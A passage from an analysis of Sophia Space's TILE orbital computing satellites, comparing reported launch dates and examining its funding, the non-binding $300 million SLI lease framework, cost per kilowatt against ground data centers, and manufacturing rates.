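*Спутники научились объединять вычислительные мощности прямо на орбите* puts the first TILE launches in 2028. Its account of the test is the same as Mediasat's, so the date probably comes from confusing the first flight with the start of sales. A summary by the law firm Knobbe Martens, citing the *New York Times*, also gives a date for orbital data centers, but this is when Sophia Space and Caltech said they hoped to have them, not a launch date.

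The date of the first TILE flight is roughly unchanged, but sales have slipped by a year. The constellation plans are harder to reconcile. In July, Alkalai described four to six satellites as a test of the complete system, with larger numbers to follow in the 2030s. Two months later, the company announced ten satellites that could start launching in 2028. If the Apex mission flies late in 2027, Sophia Space will have little time to learn from it before building the ten satellites.

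### The money and the factory

Sophia Space says it has raised $22 million in total. Its published rounds of $3.5 million, $10 million and $7 million add up to $20.5 million, so it must have received some money it didn't announce separately. The $22 million may be enough for a demonstration flight, but not for a constellation.

In September, Sophia Space (2026) announced a $300 million financing framework with SLI, an aerospace leasing company. The terms, reported in the Los Angeles Times' *Sophia Space & SLI Set $300M Framework for 10-Satellite Orbital Edge Constellation* (2026), come from a non-binding letter of support, so SLI can still withdraw. SLI would pay in stages as Sophia Space builds and launches the satellites, and would make the last payment only after they work in orbit. Sophia Space would use them under a long-term operating lease, in which the user normally pays rent and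 the leasing company remains the owner.

Renting the satellites from SLI would spare Sophia Space from selling more shares, but the company would need steady income to pay the rent. If SLI spent the full $300 million and the satellites lasted six years, the rent would have to average $50 million a year to cover the cost before interest. That is more than twice what Sophia Space has raised in total, and the company has announced one signed customer for SOOS.

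The ten satellites would have the capacity of 240 edge servers. Sophia Space calls a TILE an edge server, so this probably means 24 TILEs per satellite. At 259 watts each, the 240 TILEs would generate about 62 kilowatts, and the framework would come to nearly $5 million per kilowatt. The building, power and cooling of a data center on the ground cost at most $40,000 per kilowatt, according to Turyshev. The comparison is rough, because SLI's money would also pay for processors. But the gap is more than a hundredfold, so this constellation could pay for itself only by selling results that customers need from orbit.

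DeMillo says the challenge is manufacturing thousands of servers a month. Even at 1,000 TILEs a month, a factory would finish the 240 for the ten satellites in about a week. That rate makes sense only if Sophia Space goes on to build orbital data centers, since one 2,500-TILE array would take two and a half months.

Building 1,000 TILEs a month would also be expensive. Gaalema and colleagues estimate that high-efficiency space solar cells cost very roughly $20 to $80 per watt today. At 368 watts per TILE, the cells alone would cost $7 million to $29 million a month. Silicon cells would cost less, but they generate less power from the same area, so a one-megawatt array would need more TILEs.
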